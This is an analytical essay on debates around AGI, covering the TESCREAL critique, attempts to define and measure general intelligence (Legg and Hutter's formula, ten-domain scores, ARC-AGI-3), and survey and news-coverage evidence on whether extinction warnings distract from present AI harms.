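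Brennan mainly objects that Torres infers shared beliefs from shared assumptions. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever, and plenty of people in the technology industry have never heard of any of these movements. Others make the same point more sharply. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. James Hughes, the former head of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh call TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. The philosopher Seth Lazar finds the concept highly polemical and says it leaves out many other strands in the history of AI.

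Torres also thinks longtermism is dangerous because its supporters could sacrifice living people for trillions who might exist later. Brennan replies that Torres mistakes philosophers' thought experiments for plans. Yudkowsky once asked whether it would be better for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginable number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. He chose the torture, but nobody has acted on that answer or could. Brennan says that in practice, large donors in the movement split their money between present and future people, and that longtermists and Torres disagree mostly about facts, such as whether AI will cause extinction within thirty years. People who don't expect that will worry more about the climate than about AI.

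This is a good reply to the charge that longtermists are already doing terrible things, but a weaker one to the worry that they might, because Brennan admits that people in these movements find it hard to say when they would stop following an argument to a repugnant conclusion. Brennan also attacks Torres for wanting to end technological innovation and economic growth, and points out that premature babies depend on machines. Even if that is a fair reading of Torres, it has no bearing on whether the paper's history is correct. Brennan never discusses the descent from eugenics, which is the paper's central claim.

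### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Even if the whole genealogy is accurate, it would be a genetic fallacy to conclude that AGI is a bad aim or that the danger from it is imaginary. The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin when that origin has no bearing on whether it is true. The statistician Ronald Fisher was an enthusiastic eugenicist, but medical researchers still use his methods to test drugs, and anyone can check that the methods work.

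The origin of a claim matters more when people can't check it and have to trust whoever makes it. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is a judgement that most readers can't test, so it is reasonable to ask whether he would have said the same thing if the danger were small. The table uses invented figures for a reader who starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is serious, and then hears one warning. The witnesses in it differ in how often they would raise a false alarm.

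| Witness | Would warn if the danger were serious | Would warn if it were not | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Has some reason to exaggerate | 80% | 60% | 7% |
| Would warn whatever the facts | 80% | 80% | 5% |

The last witness's warning is worthless as evidence, so it should leave the reader's estimate at 5 percent rather than lower it. A warning from someone who stands to gain is still a reason to check other evidence. Showing that warnings are useful to AI companies can therefore remove their value as evidence, but it can't show that AI is safe. Likewise, the fact that Brennan wrote for a magazine close to one of the movements under attack doesn't show that Brennan is wrong. Readers can ignore that connection because they can examine the arguments themselves.

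Shared origins also make agreement weaker evidence. If fifty researchers all learned to fear AI from the same books and friends, their warnings are much weaker evidence than those of fifty people who reached the same view separately. This is the most useful point a critic can take from the TESCREAL paper, and it doesn't depend on the paper's claims about eugenics.

An idea's unpleasant origin can also be a reason to check whether any of the old thinking survives. After 1945 some institutions renamed their eugenic policies and continued them, so it is sensible to ask whether a company that ranks embryos by predicted IQ has kept any of the old assumptions. The evidence has to come from what the company does now. Gebru and Torres do make claims about the present, including their objection to systems with no defined task and the charge that the builders' prejudices produce systems that harm marginalised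 groups. The second claim needs more evidence than the history of the builders' ideas. In the 2010s Amazon built a recruiting program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's" because it had learned from ten years of applications that came mostly from men. Careless use of old data is enough to explain that failure, without reference to transhumanism.

### Warnings from people with less to gain

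Money explains least about the people who warned of superintelligence before there was anything to sell. The journalist Mark O'Connell spent months among them a decade ago, when Bostrom was already describing a machine that turns the whole world into paper clips. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls them as a small, vocal group of "Cassandras" at a time when AI barely figured in ordinary life. He did not believe them and thought their rationalism came close to madness, but that criticism is not about money. Ideology doesn't dictate a person's view of AI either, as Yudkowsky's case shows. According to Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, he set out as a teenager to bring superintelligence into existence and only later became its best-known opponent. He reversed his conclusion about AI but kept many of his transhumanist hopes.

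Other people gave up money or position. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. When the BBC asked him about Hubinger's figure in September 2026, he called it "not unreasonable". Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. Yoshua Bengio has spent his career mainly at a university.

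None of them is entirely disinterested. A former employee may want to justify leaving, authors want to sell books, and much of the money for research on AI risk comes from people who made fortunes in technology. Kokotajlo also belonged to the circles that Gebru and Torres describe, so his willingness to lose money is evidence that he was sincere but not that he reached his view independently. Hinton's warning is harder to explain this way, because he spent decades building neural networks before he changed his mind about the danger. Gebru herself lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, but she warns of quite different dangers.

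## Can general intelligence be defined well enough to aim at?

AGI's coherence as a goal does not depend on who profits from talk of it. Critics who call it incoherent may mean that people have never agreed on what the term means, that no intelligence is really general, or that no test could show that AGI had been achieved. These charges need separate answers because, for example, people could agree on a definition that nobody knew how to test.

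### One term with at least eight meanings

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, sort definitions of AGI by two questions in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026). The first is whether a system must already be able to do the tasks in question or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Combining the two answers to the first question with the four answers to the second gives eight kinds of AGI.

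Some definitions of AGI require a system that can already do important human tasks, while others require only that it can learn them. A system that could learn any office job in a week, but had not yet learned one, would meet only the second kind of definition. OpenAI's charter, which refers to "economically valuable work", uses the first kind. Goldfeder and colleagues reject that wording twice in their table of failed definitions, once because it is not truly general and once because nobody could assess it. The first time, they credit it to a different group of researchers, which illustrates how loosely people attribute these definitions.

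Critics are right that AGI has no agreed meaning, but this is less damaging than it sounds. The American government publishes six unemployment rates, and economists manage by saying which one they are using.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most exact definition of general intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they compared definitions by psychologists and concluded that most shared one idea, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula:

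Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A computer must be able to calculate the probabilities of its responses, and its rewards can never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
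- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's intelligence, the weighted sum of its results.

The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should predict 10, so they give simple environments more weight.

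Suppose that only two environments exist, and that in each the agent presses a left or right button ten times. One environment pays 0.1 for every press of the left button. The other pays 0.1 whenever the agent presses a different button from the time before. One agent always presses left, and the other alternates, starting with left. If the shortest programs for the two environments are 3 and 5 bits long, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and the alternating agent scores

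0.5 × 1/8 + 0.9 × 1/32 ≈ 0.091.

| Agent | Reward where left pays | Reward where switching pays | Υ if K is 3 and 5 | Υ if K is 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1.0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Alternates | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.128 |

The last column uses a different reference machine. A reference machine is like a programming language, and a language with a built-in command for "the opposite of last time" would make the switching environment the shorter one to describe. Neither agent's behaviour has changed, but the other agent now ranks as more intelligent.

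Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that it can be very large. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", with full reward for ever, or to "hell", with none, and they choose the weights so that this environment counts for 99.9 percent of the total. An agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999, whatever it does afterwards, and every other agent scores below 0.001. They also show that a suitable choice of reference machine can bring any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, as close as you like to the top score. Leike and Hutter call such reference machines unnatural, but neither they nor anyone they cite has found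 a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

No program can calculate K, either. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could calculate the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string whose shortest program exceeds a million bits. But that slightly longer program would itself produce the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Legg and Joel Veness later tried to estimate the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and conceded that the original was unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

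*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few environments with a complexity below 100 bits, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A hospital ward would take far more than 100 bits to describe, so skill at nursing would hardly affect the score.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that a program could exploit, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. This is a fair reply to the claim that nothing exact can be said about general intelligence, but it is less help to a laboratory that wants a target, because the formula gives a scale without marking where AGI begins. Legg and Hutter also did not know where people would fall on that scale. They suspected that humans might not score very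 highly, because so much of the brain specialises in handling information from the senses.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AGI is impossible if "general" means able to do anything a computer could do. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, by which all programs that learn, or that search for the best solution to a problem, perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. David Wolpert, who proved the early versions, explains this in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

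The smallest interesting case has three days, each dry (0) or wet (1), so there are eight possible functions from days to weather. A forecaster sees the first two days and has to predict the third.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | "Same as yesterday" | "Opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
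| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Both rules are right four times out of eight, and so is every other rule, because whatever the forecaster has seen, two rows still fit it, one with a dry third day and one with a wet one. The same problem applies to an optimiser, a program that looks for the highest value of an unknown function. If all functions are equally likely, the values it has already found give no information about the rest, so no optimiser can be best over all problems.

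But weather isn't like the table. If the third day matched the second 75 percent of the time, "same as yesterday" would be right that often, and the opposite prediction would be right only 25 percent of the time. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) criticises the assumption that all situations are equally likely, which Wolpert himself treats as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world.

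Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show how restrictive the assumption is. For equally likely functions, the theorem holds only if the set is "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling the values of any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. Of the 255 sets that can be chosen from the eight functions in the three-day case, only 15 are closed. The sets of functions that arise in practical problems are unlikely to be closed. For example, the 24 hourly temperatures of a day, if all different, have about 6 × 10²³ possible orders, and nearly all of them would make the temperature jump about in a way that no real day does.

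A system can therefore be good at a very wide range of real problems by exploiting what they have in common. Objects stay where people put them, causes come before effects, and the same arithmetic works in kitchens and banks. The theorem shows only that such a system would have to do badly in worlds unlike this one, not that anyone can build it. The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, as they pointed out in 2007, because their weights make some environments far more likely than others.

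Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few should outperform it. This argument would be decisive if a system had to learn every task from scratch. But they acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, and hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger. The general models that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad are one piece of evidence that breadth need not reduce performance much.

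### Whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues think humans are a bad example of general intelligence, though they are the usual one. Evolution made humans good at what their ancestors needed, such as walking, seeing and planning. Ordinary computers easily beat Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever. Bats navigate by echoes, which humans do poorly if at all. On this view, humans feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

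LeCun had already made this case publicly in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. Hassabis described brains as "extremely general" and argued that a brain resembles a Turing machine, a theoretical model of a computer, and could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

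A small calculation shows how Hassabis and LeCun can both be right. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. A rule that sorts these combinations into two groups can put each one in either group, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, or about 10^308. Nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of them. But a patient person could follow any single rule by writing down the right group for each combination in a notebook, which is Hassabis's point. With 100 questions, the notebook would need about 10^30 entries, which is LeCun's point. Nearly all of these rules are patternless lists that nobody has any reason to learn.

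Most people who want AGI want a machine that could be a nurse, an accountant or a physicist, any of which a person can become. They aren't asking for one that can learn patternless lists. The chess example doesn't show that humans lack this kind of generality, because it is about how well they play one game, not how many different things they can learn. "General" is an exaggeration if it means unlimited, but people also use the word to mean broad within limits, as in "general practitioner".

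Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new. This is a better measure than a long list of fixed skills, since a system might have prepared for everything on the list. But their definition is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI. Their abstract includes only important human tasks, while their formal definition drops that limit, so a builder would have to achieve much more to meet it. They also leave "useful" undefined. And anyone who measures the speed of learning still has to choose what the system should learn, so the measure still depends on a list of tasks.

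Their practical advice is easier to accept. They doubt that a single AI should both predict protein structures and fold laundry, and would rather combine specialized systems. A company could follow that advice and still aim for broad competence, as long as it counted the combination as one system.

### Levels and scores

Two groups have tried to make human-level generality measurable. One, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed levels of AGI in 2023 that rate performance and breadth separately. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system can reach any of these levels in one narrow field or across a wide range of mental tasks. They rated AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and the 2023 version of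 ChatGPT as general but only "emerging", the level below competent.

This scheme lets people say "competent AGI" or "expert AGI" instead of arguing about a single threshold. Someone still has to decide which tasks belong in the wide range. A model might be at the 99th percentile for writing contracts and the 10th for reading a floor plan, so its level would depend on how many tasks of each kind the examiners included.

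In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the range of abilities in advance. They define an AGI as at least as versatile and proficient in mental tasks as "a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how people's scores in different mental tests correlate. The list has ten domains, each worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

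| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, because it could not keep learning from experience. Both models lost points for retrieving memories because they often invented facts. One sample question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. Companies have since replaced GPT-5 with much stronger models, so the totals are now mainly useful for illustrating the method.

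*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, sees an advantage in the ten-domain definition because psychologists settled the domains beforehand, so nobody can claim a model has reached AGI by counting only the domains where it does well. The paper also notes that the definition covers a range of abilities but doesn't require a system to transfer them to new conditions, and that it leaves unclear whether good answers to prompts are enough to qualify.

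Legg and Hutter raised a more basic objection to this approach in 2007. Tests designed for people rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not a bundle of separate programs written to answer common test questions. That may be false of a machine, which could then score respectably and be useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent this by describing tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, and by advising examiners to reword questions that a model may have seen. This makes cheating harder but leaves more to the grader's judgement.

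Hendrycks and colleagues also admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could get nine points for being fast and lose only ten for being unable to remember anything. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores with the total.

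### The same results, averaged differently

An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. A system with scores of 90 and 10 has the same average as one with 50 and 50. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks a general intelligence should have no crippling weakness, so he uses a family of averages:

AGI(*p*) = (the mean of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*),

where *s* stands for each domain score, as a percentage, and *p* controls how far strengths may compensate for weaknesses. When *p* is 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. For scores of 90 and 10, the three averages are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati's overall measure is the average value of AGI(*p*) as *p* runs from −1 to 1.

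He applied it to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, starting from 58 for GPT-5 where their table has 57.

| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Based on the same answers, GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI by one average and less than a quarter of the way by another.

The stricter figure, however, depends on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, in effect one millionth of full marks. With one hundredth instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 and its overall measure about 36. Fourati also imagines a successor that is identical except for a score of 30 in storing memories. Its ordinary average would be three points higher, while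 his measure would rise from 24 to about 55.

Fourati points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which versions of the model scored between 10 and 18 percent. But percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by accident. The measure has a more serious problem when applied to people. A blind woman with full marks in the other nine domains would score about 38, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Fourati is right that some weaknesses are crippling, but which ones are crippling depends on what a system has to do and what help it can get, and no averaging formula can supply that information.

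### GPT-6 Astra and the claim in *Nature*

The question of what help to allow became a public dispute in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small, unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them, but when the test appeared in March, the best AI system scored about half a percent. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reporting that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another.

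A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and manages the record of what has happened so far. The foundation tests every company's model with the same standard harness and treats that result as the fair comparison. The other harness used features that OpenAI designed to manage its model's context, the material the model can consult at any moment. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

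Both numbers are correct. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with rival models, while the higher one is better evidence of what a customer could get from Astra with suitable software. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "systems", which could well include a harness. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more suspicious of a harness, because they regard long contexts and external search as "capability contortions" that hide a model's lack of real memory. Their suspicion is reasonable if the workaround fails during weeks of work. If it keeps working, a customer has little reason to care where the memory is stored, just as an employer doesn't mind that an accountant keeps a ledger.

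Even a score of 100 percent on the test would do little to settle whether a system is AGI under most definitions. The test reveals a good deal about how fast a system learns an unfamiliar game, which is close to what LeCun and his co-authors want to measure. It has no questions about speech, and it can't show whether a system outperforms humans at most paid work.

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They think a general intelligence needn't be perfect or master every subject, because no human does. This is a sensible reply to anyone who would withhold the term until a machine never makes a mistake. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the conclusion because they don't accept that language alone is sufficient for general intelligence. They cite Apple co-founder Steve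 Wozniak's Coffee Test, which a machine passes if it can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

Consider a model that passes every written examination, forgets each conversation when it ends and has no body. Chen and colleagues could call it generally intelligent. It could score at most 90 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, which counts memory but not physical ability. It would fail Wozniak's kitchen test because it has no body. Whether it met OpenAI's definition would depend on how much paid work such a model can do, which written examinations don't measure. The four definitions could give different answers even if everyone agreed on every fact about the model.

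### What would settle each charge

Critics say that "AGI" has no agreed meaning. People who use the term could respond by giving their definition and an example of a system that would fall just short of it. This matters most where money or law depends on the term. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, which the panel can do only once it has been told which definition to use.

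The objection that no intelligence is general is partly a dispute over wording, which disappears if "general" doesn't mean "unlimited". The rest of the objection is LeCun's bet that specialized systems will outperform broad ones. Researchers could test this by giving one broad system and a set of specialized systems the same budget, then comparing them on tasks the builders knew about in advance and tasks they didn't. If the specialized systems clearly won on the known tasks and the broad system couldn't handle the new ones, broad competence would be a poor goal, even though it was clearly defined.

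To answer the charge that no measurement could show that AGI had arrived, examiners would have to choose the tasks, weights, averaging method, permitted harness and human comparison group before seeing any results, and keep the questions secret from the companies. A system that passed would be AGI only by that definition. Employers could then check the definition by giving the system ordinary jobs for several months. If a system could pass the test but not hold down a job, the test would be a bad measure of "economically valuable work".

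## Does concern about the future reduce concern about the present?

Critics can test the distraction argument without agreeing on what AGI is. Attention to extinction or superintelligence might draw public concern, news coverage, money or legislators' time away from present harms. Researchers have run experiments only on public concern. The evidence on the other three consists of counts and totals, which are harder to interpret than they look.

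Attention to present harms can grow even while concern about the future displaces some of it. Suppose a newspaper published 100 articles on biased software in 2022 and 150 in 2024, while its articles on extinction rose from 5 to 60. If it would have published 190 articles on bias in 2024 had nobody mentioned extinction, then coverage of extinction displaced 40 of them. A fall in attention to present harms, meanwhile, might have some other cause.

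### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans on 1 February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June.

Each experiment divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across topics.

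Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi added likelihood and impact in Study 2 because they realised that the capability question might mix the two. Study 3 used all three measures.

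The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings. A P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and 0.00 means less than 0.005. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few would look significant by chance, so they also report P-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
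|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
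| Impact, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines changed people's views, since those who read about existential risk thought AI was more capable of causing it. Six of the seven changes for immediate harms are positive, whereas they should all be negative if the distraction argument were true of individuals. However, only the change from Study 1 is clearly different from zero after the adjustment. It fits the view in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. In every group in Study 3, including the one that had just read about extinction, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

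The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is what a critic would predict, since it means that people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The adjusted P-value of 0.051 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the evidence is hardly weaker than if it had been just below.

Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Its estimate of +0.11, with a P-value of 0.45, implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40. That range includes a small fall but excludes one of 0.42. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which chance could easily produce. But half the people in Study 2 were British, and everyone in Study 3 was American. If the headlines distracted only British readers, Study 3 could not have detected the effect.

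The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that the discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### What five headlines cannot show

The participants read the headlines and gave their ratings in the same session, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of months of alarming news. By 2024 many people in the control group had probably already heard the extinction warnings, so five more headlines might have had little effect even if the original publicity had a large one.

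A rating scale also lets people give a high score to everything. A woman can rate both extinction and deepfakes at 9 out of 10, but if she has £20 to give to charity, whatever she gives to one cause can't go to the other. The distraction argument is mostly about this kind of choice.

The experiments also don't test whether editors' choices could cause displacement. An editor with room for a single article on AI may choose one about extinction over one about benefit software, and readers then never learn about the software. Hoes and Gilardi chose what their participants read, so they could measure how readers respond to a headline but not how editors choose one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open how institutions set agendas, fund work, choose experts and regulate.

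### Which warnings move people to act

People may worry about a problem without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested which warnings about AI would make Americans more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

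Among the themes, jobs scored highest, children also scored well, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Unlike the Zurich rating scales, this method forces people to choose. But one theme has to come last, even if all six would persuade people to act. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a badly worded message about extinction could have lowered the average for that theme. The test took place eleven months before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so its ranking may be out of date.

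If the risk of extinction motivates people so little, it is unlikely to be using up much of the public's willingness to campaign. But the survey did not measure whether hearing about extinction makes people less willing to act on jobs, so it is only indirect evidence against the claim that concern about the future displaces concern about the present. Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because laws that respond to those worries, such as compulsory testing and outside audits, could also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

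Google searches give a rough record of what people look up unprompted. In data from the beginning of 2022 to late 2023, after allowing for interest in AI as a whole, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. For most other subjects and critics there was no clear link. Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, all critics of the industry who stress present harms, gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time of the extinction warnings. This is weak evidence against the idea that the warnings drew audiences away from such experts, although it does not show whom ministers were listening to.

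Later search data show that interest in extinction was small. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, and the British summit on AI safety that November hardly affected them. In August 2025, news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked at length with a chatbot, caused a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide". Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose at the same time, so news of one present harm apparently increased public interest in regulation more than two years of warnings about extinction had.

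### What the news covers

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* explains that a large debate about extinction might crowd out other subjects, even if individuals can worry about several things at once, because attention is finite and people look to one another to decide what deserves it. This crowding out would show in news coverage, among other places.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the largest count so far in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They examined English-language news articles from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used the language model GPT-4o to find those that described harm from AI and sort the harms into types. An article could mention more than one type.

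| Type of harm | Examples | Share of 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse imagery, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

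Extinction and loss of control appeared in about one article in fourteen, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the press is obsessed with doomsday. But they appeared almost four times as often as damage to the environment. This gives some support to the view that journalists neglected the water and electricity used by data centres, though the count cannot show that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of environmental damage.

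The figures have large margins of error. GPT-4o agreed only moderately well with human readers about how to classify harms. The researchers kept the six types for which it found at least 70 percent of the cases that people had found, but it also put some harms in the wrong type. They could download only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, mainly because of paywalls. They also combined the data from all 34 months, so the results don't show whether coverage of bias fell when coverage of extinction rose in spring 2023.

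In the same articles, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent against 6.8 percent) and environmental damage less often (0.7 against 2.4). However, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports that in the United States, discrimination or toxic content appeared in 36.1 percent of the articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-leaning ones. If extinction were crowding out present harms in general, right-leaning outlets should have written less about discrimination too.

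However, the two sides focused on different victims. Right-leaning outlets complained about bias against conservatives and about Google's Gemini drawing America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when facial recognition wrongly identified her as a carjacker. An outlet's politics seem to influence which present harms it covers far more than its interest in extinction risk does.

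Stories about product launches are a more obvious competitor for space in the news, because there are more of them than stories about extinction. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review of 30 studies of AI in the news, in which Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found a more cautious tone in three leading American dailies, which emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. The tone was more favourable when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it.

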